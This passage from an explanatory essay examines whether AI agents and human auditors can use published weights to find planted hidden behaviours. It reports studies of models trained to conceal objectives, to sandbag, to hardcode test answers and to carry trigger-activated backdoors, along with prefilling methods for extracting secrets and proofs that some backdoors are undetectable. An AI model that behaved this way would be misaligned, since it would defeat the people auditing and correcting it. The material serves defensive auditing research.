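size = √(w1² + w2² + … + w32²)
```

and colour its square accordingly. In the map of the agent in Breakout, the paddle appears as a line along the bottom row. Pong's is a column, and the map for Pac-Man shows the corridors of the maze. A person could name the games from these maps too.

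The maps appear because the slope for a first-layer weight is its input multiplied by the slope for the neuron's sum. If the paddle never visits a square, that square's input is always 0, so the slope is also 0 and the weight keeps its small starting value. The first layer therefore records where things were during training. Finke used a similar clue when he looked for tokens with unusually short rows in GPT-OSS's embeddings. In both cases, the weights nearest the input revealed something about the training data, which is different from revealing what the network does with that data.

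It also helped that the games were familiar. Picking one game out of four takes as much information as two yes-or-no answers, and picking one out of fifty takes fewer than six. A paddle on the bottom row provides most of that information.

To test Astra without a familiar answer, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games, two of which they had designed themselves. In one, the agent is an asteroid that has to hit a spaceship on the bottom row while dodging its bullets. In all three attempts, Astra described the layout almost perfectly, with an agent that descends, steers around moving hazards and reaches a moving target. But it called the game Frogger every time and never identified the ship as the source of the hazards.

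Another was Whac-A-Mole, which Astra named correctly in all three attempts. It still got the rules wrong: it described the agent as collecting a mole by stepping on it, but the agent has to stand still to whack it. An earlier, less trained version of the network had never learned to use three of the nine holes. Astra's description of that version left out the same three holes and identified the game as a treasure hunt. Astra had evidently read the layout from the weights, and could name the game only once the layout was complete enough to recognise.

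The third game was a shooter in which the agent stays on the middle row, and the "up" and "down" actions fire at targets. Here Astra did infer a rule about what the network does, but only in one of three attempts. It reasoned that an agent that never leaves its row must use those actions for something other than moving, and suggested shooting, with 64% confidence.

Ahmed found a similar pattern in image classifiers. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small networks, about 125,000 each, but no tools or class names. Opus was good at local arithmetic. For one network that had stopped after three training updates, it worked out that there had been about three. It relied partly on running averages stored with the weights. In the usual software, each update replaces a tenth of the old average, so after three updates 0.9³, or 73%, of the starting value remains.

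Opus did much worse at saying what the networks were for. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. It also correctly noticed that the last layer's weights separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, the vehicles in the collection's usual order, from the rest. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, Opus found the new grouping but interpreted it using the old order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also attributed all three of his fast-food networks to CIFAR-10, and described a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as one for photographs of animals.

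Most of Ahmed's results come from single attempts, and he did not test Astra. His experiment also exposes a limit that no reader can fully overcome, because a classifier's weight file does not record whether output 2 means "bird" or "aeroplane". People agree on those labels outside the network. Language model files are easier to read in this respect because they come with a tokenizer, which links every input and output to a piece of text.

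### Repairing a model that repeated itself

According to Honnibal, whose criticism Goworek and colleagues cite, only three experiments in the MIT post used raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model also involved Python. In one of them, Astra identified the language that a tiny transformer had learned. This may not require finding much in the weights. A model that predicts text letter by letter has to learn which letters tend to follow which, and only some languages nearly always put a *u* after a *q*.

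In another, harder test, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It succeeded once it could look at the models' attention patterns, which exist only while a model is processing text.

The result that attracted the most attention was a repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that, as its developers warn, tends to repeat the same reasoning until it runs out of space. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Astra had practice problems in mathematics and could run the model in up to 50 rounds of tests. In an initial trial, 85 of 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the activations that neurons in layers 15 and 19 were writing to, and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, to weaken it. The Russian business magazine Инк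 says the successful session took about 20 hours.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that hit the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the first. Only 7% of the answers finished before the repair, so the model could hardly have scored much more than 7.9%. Afterwards about 67% finished, and if all the unfinished answers were wrong, the model got roughly 70% of the finished ones right. Evidently it could already do much of the mathematics before the repair. Curtis Pyke, another critic whom Goworek and colleagues cite, found that the improvement shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities.

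Takehi and his co-authors ran a comparison with Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops. At best, Astra raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%, a gain of four or five problems. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей (2026)*, another Russian report, explains that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause.

A repair like this shows less understanding than it may seem to. Astra needed to find one direction with a large effect, and could test each idea by running the model. As Ahmed points out, someone can find an edit that improves a score by searching, without understanding why it works. People could already edit weights for a purpose. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) lists several older methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, which change individual facts in a language model. On *WeightBench*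 (2026), a set of tests for reading, fixing and writing weights, models still lacked the precision to repair a network without serious damage elsewhere.

Goedecke went through the Qwen repair and concluded that Astra took the same steps a human researcher would. Neel Nanda similarly called the work "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". These are good objections to the word "natively", but they don't cast doubt on the repair itself. An agent that does ordinary research for 20 hours without supervision could be very useful for understanding published models, since there are far more models than researchers. Goworek and colleagues likewise think agents could take over repetitive inspection even if they are no better at it than people.

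Fazl Barez, a researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably has these abilities only because its training included earlier experiments by people. According to the same article, a comprehensive understanding of the most advanced models is still far off. The networks in the MIT post are thousands of times smaller than Astra. If Barez is right, Astra may do well on faults like those in published research and badly on kinds nobody has written about.

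### Turning weights back into a program

In one experiment, models did explain a whole network from its weights. Takehi and his co-authors had asked Astra to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, rather than train one, and the network played well. Goworek and colleagues repeated this, then gave a new network's weights to two agents, one running on Astra and one on Opus 5.5, and asked them to turn the network into an ordinary Python program. The agents knew the rules of the game and could do calculations on the weights, but were told not to run any part of the network.

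Both agents finished within about six minutes. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions that Goworek and colleagues tried. The agents also agreed on how the network works. It ignores the bricks. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

This is a complete explanation by almost any standard, but the network was easy to interpret. Astra had first worked out a strategy and then translated it into weights, much as someone wrote the exclusive-or network by hand. In the Breakout network that the MIT post describes, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. A network trained to play the game has hardly any zero weights, and its typical weight is tiny.

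Many tasks may have no short program to recover from a trained network. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images, and the resulting network scored about 50%. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scores 82%, and a trained network of the same size scores 97%. Nobody has found a way to state in a few lines what the trained network has learned beyond the averages.

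### Looking for a poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues also tried reading the raw weights of language models. They trained two small models with 190 million weights each and gave one of them a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, a keyword made the model write gibberish. Astra had to say which model had the backdoor by opening the files, without using a program to calculate anything.

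Astra was right in all ten attempts when the poisoned examples had been part of the training from the start, and in seven of ten when they came at the end. Coin tosses would do at least as well as seven of ten about one time in six. Its evidence in the first case again came from the edge of the network, where training had changed the embeddings of a few rare tokens in one model but not in the other. Astra assumed that these tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

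In a harder test, Astra had to tell which of two sets of changes to a model was harmless and which made the model lie or run a scam. It chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases, a score that guessing would match or beat about 1% of the time. It never found a backdoor's trigger or worked out what a malicious model did.

A network's size can make its weights impractical to read in full. A number such as −0.180 and the space after it take up seven characters, so the weights of a game network come to about 120,000 characters, which a language model can read at once. The two models, poisoned and clean, come to well over two billion characters. In some attempts, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of turns after reading around 10 million tokens, which would cover less than 3% of the weights even at one token per weight. *Mixed Signals* (2026) notes that weight-space programming has worked at a scale where every weight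 can be read. Beyond that scale, the reader has to choose which weights to examine.

### What a blind test would have to show

The experiments so far don't show whether a model could explain a large network that had learned something unfamiliar. A good test would use unpublished networks. This matters more now that the MIT group has put its networks and logs online, where future models can learn from them. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) took this precaution when testing models' ability to write weights, using 20 families of games that he created and never released.

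The testers should also remove clues from the order of the network's inputs and outputs. In a game network, they could shuffle the 100 squares and reorder the first-layer weights to match. The network would compute the same thing, but the heatmap would no longer look like a maze or a row of bricks. A reader that could still explain how the network chooses its moves would have traced the computation, not just recognised a picture. The testers could renumber the outputs for the same reason, as Ahmed did.

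The reader should then write a program that predicts the network's choices before anyone runs the network. The program's score should be compared with what a good guess would achieve. Suppose any sensible Breakout program agrees with the network in 80% of positions. A reader whose program agrees in 84% has explained only a fifth of the remaining 20%. The most informative positions are those where the network plays badly, because knowing which game it plays gives no hint of its mistakes.

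Testers couldn't reasonably demand a complete program for a language model with billions of weights, but they could ask for predictions about a particular behaviour. Astra found the cause of Qwen's loops after watching the model loop. A model would give much stronger evidence that it can read weights if, given only the files, it predicted that Qwen would get stuck, which layers would cause it and on which problems it would happen, and the first run confirmed this.

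## Do auditors with the weights find more than auditors without them?

People can find a fault in a model without explaining how the whole model works. A regulator might therefore want published weights only to help auditors catch problems they would otherwise miss. Researchers test whether weights help in this way with auditing games, in which they train a model to have some undesirable behaviour and to hide it, and then see which auditors find it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they know what there is to find, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

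### The game of March 2025

Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game. They trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to not admit that this was its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective.

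The teams got some of their evidence by using sparse autoencoders to see which features were active inside the model. But Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no activations. The investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in the assistant's replies may reveal it when writing as the user.

Auditors may also find clues in the training data, which makes it hard to say how much the weights contributed. Marks and colleagues planted the behaviour partly through documents, so a search of the data could reveal it in plain English. If a team with both the weights and the data succeeds and a team with neither fails, the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference. The usual terminology also blurs the distinction. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026)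 counts training data and records of the training process as part of white-box access, but someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets neither.

A later version of the game dealt with this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a new tool for investigating the misaligned model. The tool uses two copies of a language model. One learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild them from the description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error.

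In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, agents audited a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and those with the tool found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than those without it. Agents with the tool could also succeed without the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say was not true of earlier work. So a model's activations can contain useful clues of their own. The success rate was still low. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts it at 12 to 15%, four to five times the baselines. The tool's descriptions also sometimes include false claims about the text the model is reading.

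### Getting a model to reveal a secret

Reading activations is not always the best way to extract a secret from a model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one obeyed an encoded instruction, and one answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

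Prefilling was the most effective text-only method. The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and the method of writing the user's message both succeeded over 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into words, also helped, but less. No method did much to reveal the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly, although prefilling worked notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

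Cywiński and colleagues plausibly explain why reading the model's internals gave weaker results. A model can refuse a direct question about its secret without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations then. On ordinary requests, where the model was using the secret, readings of its activations raised the auditor's success in most of the tests. The same readings taken from the original model, before it learned the secret, generally did not help.

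In an earlier draft, the internal tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues had trained that model on little except the secret, which constantly biased its activations towards the word. When they retrained it with ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools' advantage shrank.

These results don't show that auditors can do without the weights, because a developer's API may not allow the most effective black-box methods. Cywiński and colleagues class prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply, as a black-box method because it involves only text, but they note that some of their black-box methods go beyond standard API access. A developer can stop outsiders from prefilling or from writing the user's side of a conversation, while anyone running a downloaded model can do both. Published weights therefore give outsiders reliable access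 to these methods, and comparing internal tools with text-based tools understates the value of the weights.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 modified copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some copies secretly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method penalised confessions directly.

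The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned each target model at length, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. In the best tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. These tools raised success to 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when the target wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% with prefilling, where the target continued a reply whose opening had been written for it.

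Five internal tools did much less for the agent. On average, they changed its success rate as follows:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | about 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

There are 14 models of each type, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

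Averages hide some large differences between behaviours. One model, trained on documents, was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and 15 by prefilling with varied prompts. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. But when the agent made that model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which helped the agent identify the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

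Some failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another internal tool pushed models towards honesty but often produced false confessions. The agent followed these leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

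### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

An auditor needs internal tools less if the model explains itself truthfully. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small models to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. Each case had ten facts, such as the car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false one, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

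When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or absent, methods that use gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests why. A gradient measures how much a fact affects the decision, while most of the other readings mainly reflect which facts are in the input. If a car is red, a feature for "red" may be active whether or not colour affects the model's decision. An auditor trying to recover the rule needs to know which facts matter, and can't learn that from a list of active features.

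They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

```
0 ≤ best accuracy with tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I ÷ 2)
```

Here *I* is the information that the tool gives about the model's decisions beyond what the auditor already has from the model's answers and explanations. If *I* is zero, even a perfect auditor gains nothing from the tool. The zero on the left means that the tool can't make a perfect auditor do worse, because the auditor can ignore its output. The losses in AuditBench therefore reflect the agent's limited effort and how it used its tools, and do not show that the activations contained nothing useful.

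The upper limit is not much help in practice, though. It allows a gain of five percentage points when *I* is only 0.005 nats, so a tool that reveals very little could in principle produce the gains that Zhong and colleagues measured.

### Investigators who can retrain the model

Weights also let investigators train a model further, which may reveal more than reading its activations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with human investigators. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three had harmless oddities meant to mislead the investigators. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

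In the first phase, the investigators spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes on the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also raised false alarms, and the investigators found it hard to know when to trust them.

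In the second phase, the auditors had up to 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They still got only two right, while coin tosses would average two and a half. But training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so improvement was not proof of sandbagging. Recovering a model's full performance may be enough for someone who wants to know how capable it is. Che, Casper and colleagues likewise found that evaluators can test models more rigorously by altering weights or activations than by varying the input alone (*Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, on the AI Security Institute's website).

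Taylor and colleagues had only one team of investigators, and it had learned more about the models by the time it could train them. The game therefore does not measure how much better a team does with the weights than an equally experienced team without them.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after further training, auditors can look for what the training changed. They run both versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. They can then exaggerate the difference while the newer version writes:

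```
difference = average activations after − average activations before
altered activations = activations + strength × difference
```

If the further training taught the model to bring up submarines, for example, the altered model may mention them in replies about something else, so an auditor doesn't need to have guessed that submarines were the problem. In earlier work, Julian Minder and others found that altering a model this way was often enough to reveal what somebody had planted.

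In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on the method of planting. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often, which meant that any difference in how easily a tool found the habit would come mostly from how they had planted it.

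In the tests where tools found more than noise, they worked better when they could compare a model with its original version. How the habit was planted also made a large difference. In one method, Szablewski and colleagues built the habit into part of the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to read. They also trained fresh models on the answers of models that already had a habit. Activation oracles identified the habit in these fresh models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly.

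This gives outsiders a good reason to want more than one set of weights, such as the checkpoints Ai2 releases for OLMo. But the comparison cannot reveal a problem already in the earlier version, because subtraction removes whatever the two share. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural earlier version to compare against.

### Planted and natural behaviours

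These experiments are useful to a regulator only if planted behaviours resemble those that arise in ordinary training. Researchers often suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because brief training on one subject leaves obvious traces. The secret-word model in Cywiński and colleagues' earlier draft is an example, and results from the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained more realistically also support this suspicion.

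But planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that displayed the same habit about 71% of the time. One could still hold a normal conversation, while the other was damaged and repeated itself. The logit lens produced relevant words more often for the undamaged model. Across 19 small models, the lens's success rose with their scores on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This small sample doesn't prove that the damage hid the habits, but it does mean that researchers can't assume internal tools would do worse on real models than on test models.

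The best evidence on natural behaviours is discouraging for internal tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd things that models did without anybody training them to. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when `max` is 10 and `min` is 2. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, typically giving 9 as the upper limit. It made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after Karvonen and colleagues renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, so the original names were apparently the cause.

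Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a test. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models in the main experiment. Using models from two other companies as the agent did not change this result.

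Their explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place, such as activity for "submarine" while the model reads about gardening. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the text. A tool might report that Gemma is representing a maximum and a range, but the auditor can already see both in the script and needs to know that one caused the mistake about the other. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated a cause only 0.6% of the time.

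This is a serious result, but it covers only some of the tools that access to the weights allows. All three tools tested read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded experiments that alter activations, because those would come close to giving away the answer. They also did not test gradients, the tool that helped in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. They acknowledge that anyone who can query the model could settle these questions by editing the prompt. Internal tools would be more valuable for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

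Anthropic has used internal tools on natural behaviours in its own models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Output from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the problem. A tool could still save work by picking the right guess from a long list, but the prediction test measured roughly that ability and showed no benefit. Confirming the cause also required the training data, which someone with only the published weights would not have had.

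### The comparison that nobody has made

So internal tools sometimes find what questioning misses, but clever questioning usually does as well or better, and nobody has properly measured what the weights add. To do that, researchers would assign investigators at random to four groups:

| | No training data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| **API only** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Weights** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

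Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show what an outsider gains from an open-weight release, and comparing groups 2 and 4 would show what the weights add for someone who already has the data. A fifth group should have an API that allows prefilling and raw text. If this group did as well as group 3, developers could give auditors most of the benefit without publishing anything.

Every group would need the same budget and the same amount of time, including time to learn the tools. Some models should have nothing planted in them, so that auditors can't do well by reporting a planted fault in every model. Some should also have natural faults that a developer has already found and explained but not made public.

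Such an experiment would have to be large. If investigators succeeded 35% of the time without the weights and 45% with them, researchers would need about 370 independent investigations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Human teams are too scarce for that, so agents would have to run most of the investigations. Having agents investigate the same few models repeatedly would not be enough, because the results would depend too much on which behaviours the researchers chose. AuditBench, for example, has 896 attempts for each tool but covers only 14 behaviours.

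## Can published weights show that a hidden behaviour is absent?

An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour can prove it to anyone by producing the prompt that triggers it. Proving that a behaviour is absent is harder, because finding nothing could mean either that the model is harmless or that the auditor missed something. A regulator deciding whether a hospital can use a model wants to know that a certain behaviour will never occur, which is a claim about every prompt anyone might type.

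The standard example of a hidden behaviour is a backdoor whose trigger the auditor does not know. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. One model agreed with the user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:" and otherwise behaved normally.

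### Counting the prompts

That model's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four. Suppose an examiner could test a million possible triggers a second:

| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 1.2 × 10^14 | just under 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 5.8 × 10^18 | 185,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | 9 billion years |

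Testing a random sample gives a weaker kind of assurance. If the behaviour never appears in a million prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, the examiner can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about three such prompts in a million. This is useful against unintended behaviour but nearly useless against a backdoor, because an attacker will choose a trigger that ordinary users never type.

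The weights seem to offer a way round this, since together with the architecture they fix the probability of every response to every prompt. For a small enough network, they do. The output of the hand-made exclusive-or network depends only on *s*, the sum of its two inputs:

```
s below 0:       y = 0
s from 0 to 1:   y = s
s above 1:       y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s
```

So the output never exceeds 1, whatever the inputs. If an output of 2 were the dangerous behaviour, these three lines would prove that it is absent for infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

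### Networks that contain puzzles

This kind of proof is hard to extend to larger networks because a network can contain a puzzle. Suppose the inputs are switches, 1 for on and 0 for off, and a rule requires that x1 is on, or x2 is off, or x3 is on. The neuron

```
h = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)
```

is 1 when the switches break the rule and 0 when they obey it. Give a network one such neuron for every rule, and the output

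```
y = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2 − h3 − …)
```

Then *y* is 1 only when the switches obey all the rules at once. Anyone who could tell whether this network ever outputs 1 could therefore tell whether the rules are compatible. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, and it is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, whereas trying every setting takes twice as long with each extra switch. Nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

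It can also be harder to prove to other people that a behaviour is absent than that it is present. If a setting satisfies every rule, they can easily check it, but if no setting does, no known method always gives a short proof that they can check.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how hard questions like these are to answer for different kinds of model. One question is how few features of an input must change to alter the model's answer. A computer can work this out quickly for a single neuron or a decision tree, but the problem is NP-hard for networks with hidden layers. Another is whether some features guarantee the answer whatever the others are, which is close to what an auditor needs to know to rule out a trigger. This question is also easy to answer for the simpler models but intractable for networks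 in general.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham reached a similar conclusion about circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. They found that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable, and that many remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. They also identified more modest questions that computers can answer quickly.

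These results are about the worst case. If the usual belief is right, no fast method works on every network, including networks built to contain a difficult puzzle. A fast method might still work on nearly all the networks people actually train. Chip designers routinely solve satisfiability problems with huge numbers of switches, because the problems in their work have regularities that software can exploit. Experiments would have to show whether gradient descent leaves similar regularities in networks.

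### Secrets that nobody tried to hide

An experiment in June 2026 gives some reason to doubt that published weights can show that a hidden behaviour is absent. Researchers trained small networks to recognise 16 secret strings of 0s and 1s, then tried to recover the strings from the networks. They used ordinary training and did not design the weights to hide anything. Each search method had about 2% of the computing needed to try every string, so random guessing would find about 0.3 of the 16 on average.

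The outcome depended on which other strings the networks saw in training. Some networks saw only random ones, while others also saw near misses, which are secrets with a few digits changed. The table gives the average number of secrets that the best method found, as a range over four activation functions:

| Hidden layers | Trained on random strings | Trained on near misses too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.75 to 16 | 12.75 to 16 |
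| 2 | 13.75 to 16 | 0.25 to 4.25 |
| 3 | 9.5 to 14.5 | 0.25 to 2 |

Near misses probably matter because most of the methods change a digit, keep the change if the network's output rises, and repeat. Training on near misses teaches the network not to raise its output until the whole string is right.

The researchers also trained a second network to read the secrets from the weights. For 64-digit strings and networks with three hidden layers, its best 16 guesses included 1.82 of the secrets on average, and its best 1,024 included 3.28. There are 1.8 × 10^19 strings of that length, so the second network must have extracted information from the weights, but it still missed most of the secrets.

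The networks were tiny, and the fact that these methods failed does not prove that every method would. Random strings are also an extreme case, since knowing fifteen of them does not help to find the sixteenth. The triggers of a language model's behaviours may be more closely related to each other. But the result undermines the assumption that a behaviour must be easy to find if nobody tried to hide it.

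### The theorem of 2022

A developer who sets out to hide a behaviour can hide it much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells the key. A customer who buys the key can guarantee approval by making tiny changes to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

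They proved that for some kinds of network the bank could not detect this, even with all the weights and the training data. To state the result, define an examiner's advantage as

```
advantage = | P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags a clean model) |
```

Under the theorem, every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. An efficient examiner who flags 90% of the backdoored models must also flag almost exactly 90% of the clean ones. "Efficient" again means that the examiner's time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

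The theorem covers classifiers with one hidden layer, in which the weights into that layer are random and training sets only the output weights. There are two versions:

| Activation function | Problem that must be hard |
|---|---|
| Cosine | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices |
| ReLU | Sparse PCA, or finding a faint pattern planted in random data |

The first assumption is reasonable, since cryptographers already rely on the hardness of lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The dishonest company can even follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, because it only needs to tamper with the random numbers.

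Goldwasser and colleagues proved a weaker result for classifiers of any kind, assuming only that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. An examiner who can only query the model cannot detect the backdoor. An examiner who has the weights might notice something odd, but could not find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

Neither result shows that an undetectable backdoor could exist in today's language models, whose training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their backdoor that can't be detected even with access to the weights as a proof of concept, and leave open whether it would survive further training. They also show that adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the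 inputs.

### Extensions and a limit

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to deep networks with a random first layer that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must not exaggerate or flatten differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored networks from the clean ones, and more compression in the first layer makes them harder to tell apart.

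This backdoor is narrower, though. It lets the trainer take any input and find a quite different one that the network treats as nearly the same. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently without the key. The weights reveal so little about the backdoor because the dishonest trainer's advantage is mainly knowing where a pair is.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension that covers some language models. It is far from practical and depends on a form of encryption for programs that takes a great deal of computation. Even the models without a hidden behaviour have to contain scrambled circuits. So the theorem so far covers only language models that are built in an artificial way.

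Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who only poison the training data. Suppose an attacker trains a model to learn a secret rule for recognising triggers, using 10,000 examples labelled as triggers or not. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the attacker to install. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

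This helps someone who has already seen an attack and wants to block the next one. It is of little use to an auditor who wants to know whether a backdoor exists, because the auditor has no labelled triggers. Kaneko states that the theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting its presence.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Researchers can sometimes prove things about a trained network, and understanding the network makes the proofs shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with a single attention layer and no layers of neurons, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They wanted to prove that a model's accuracy over all possible inputs was at least a certain figure.

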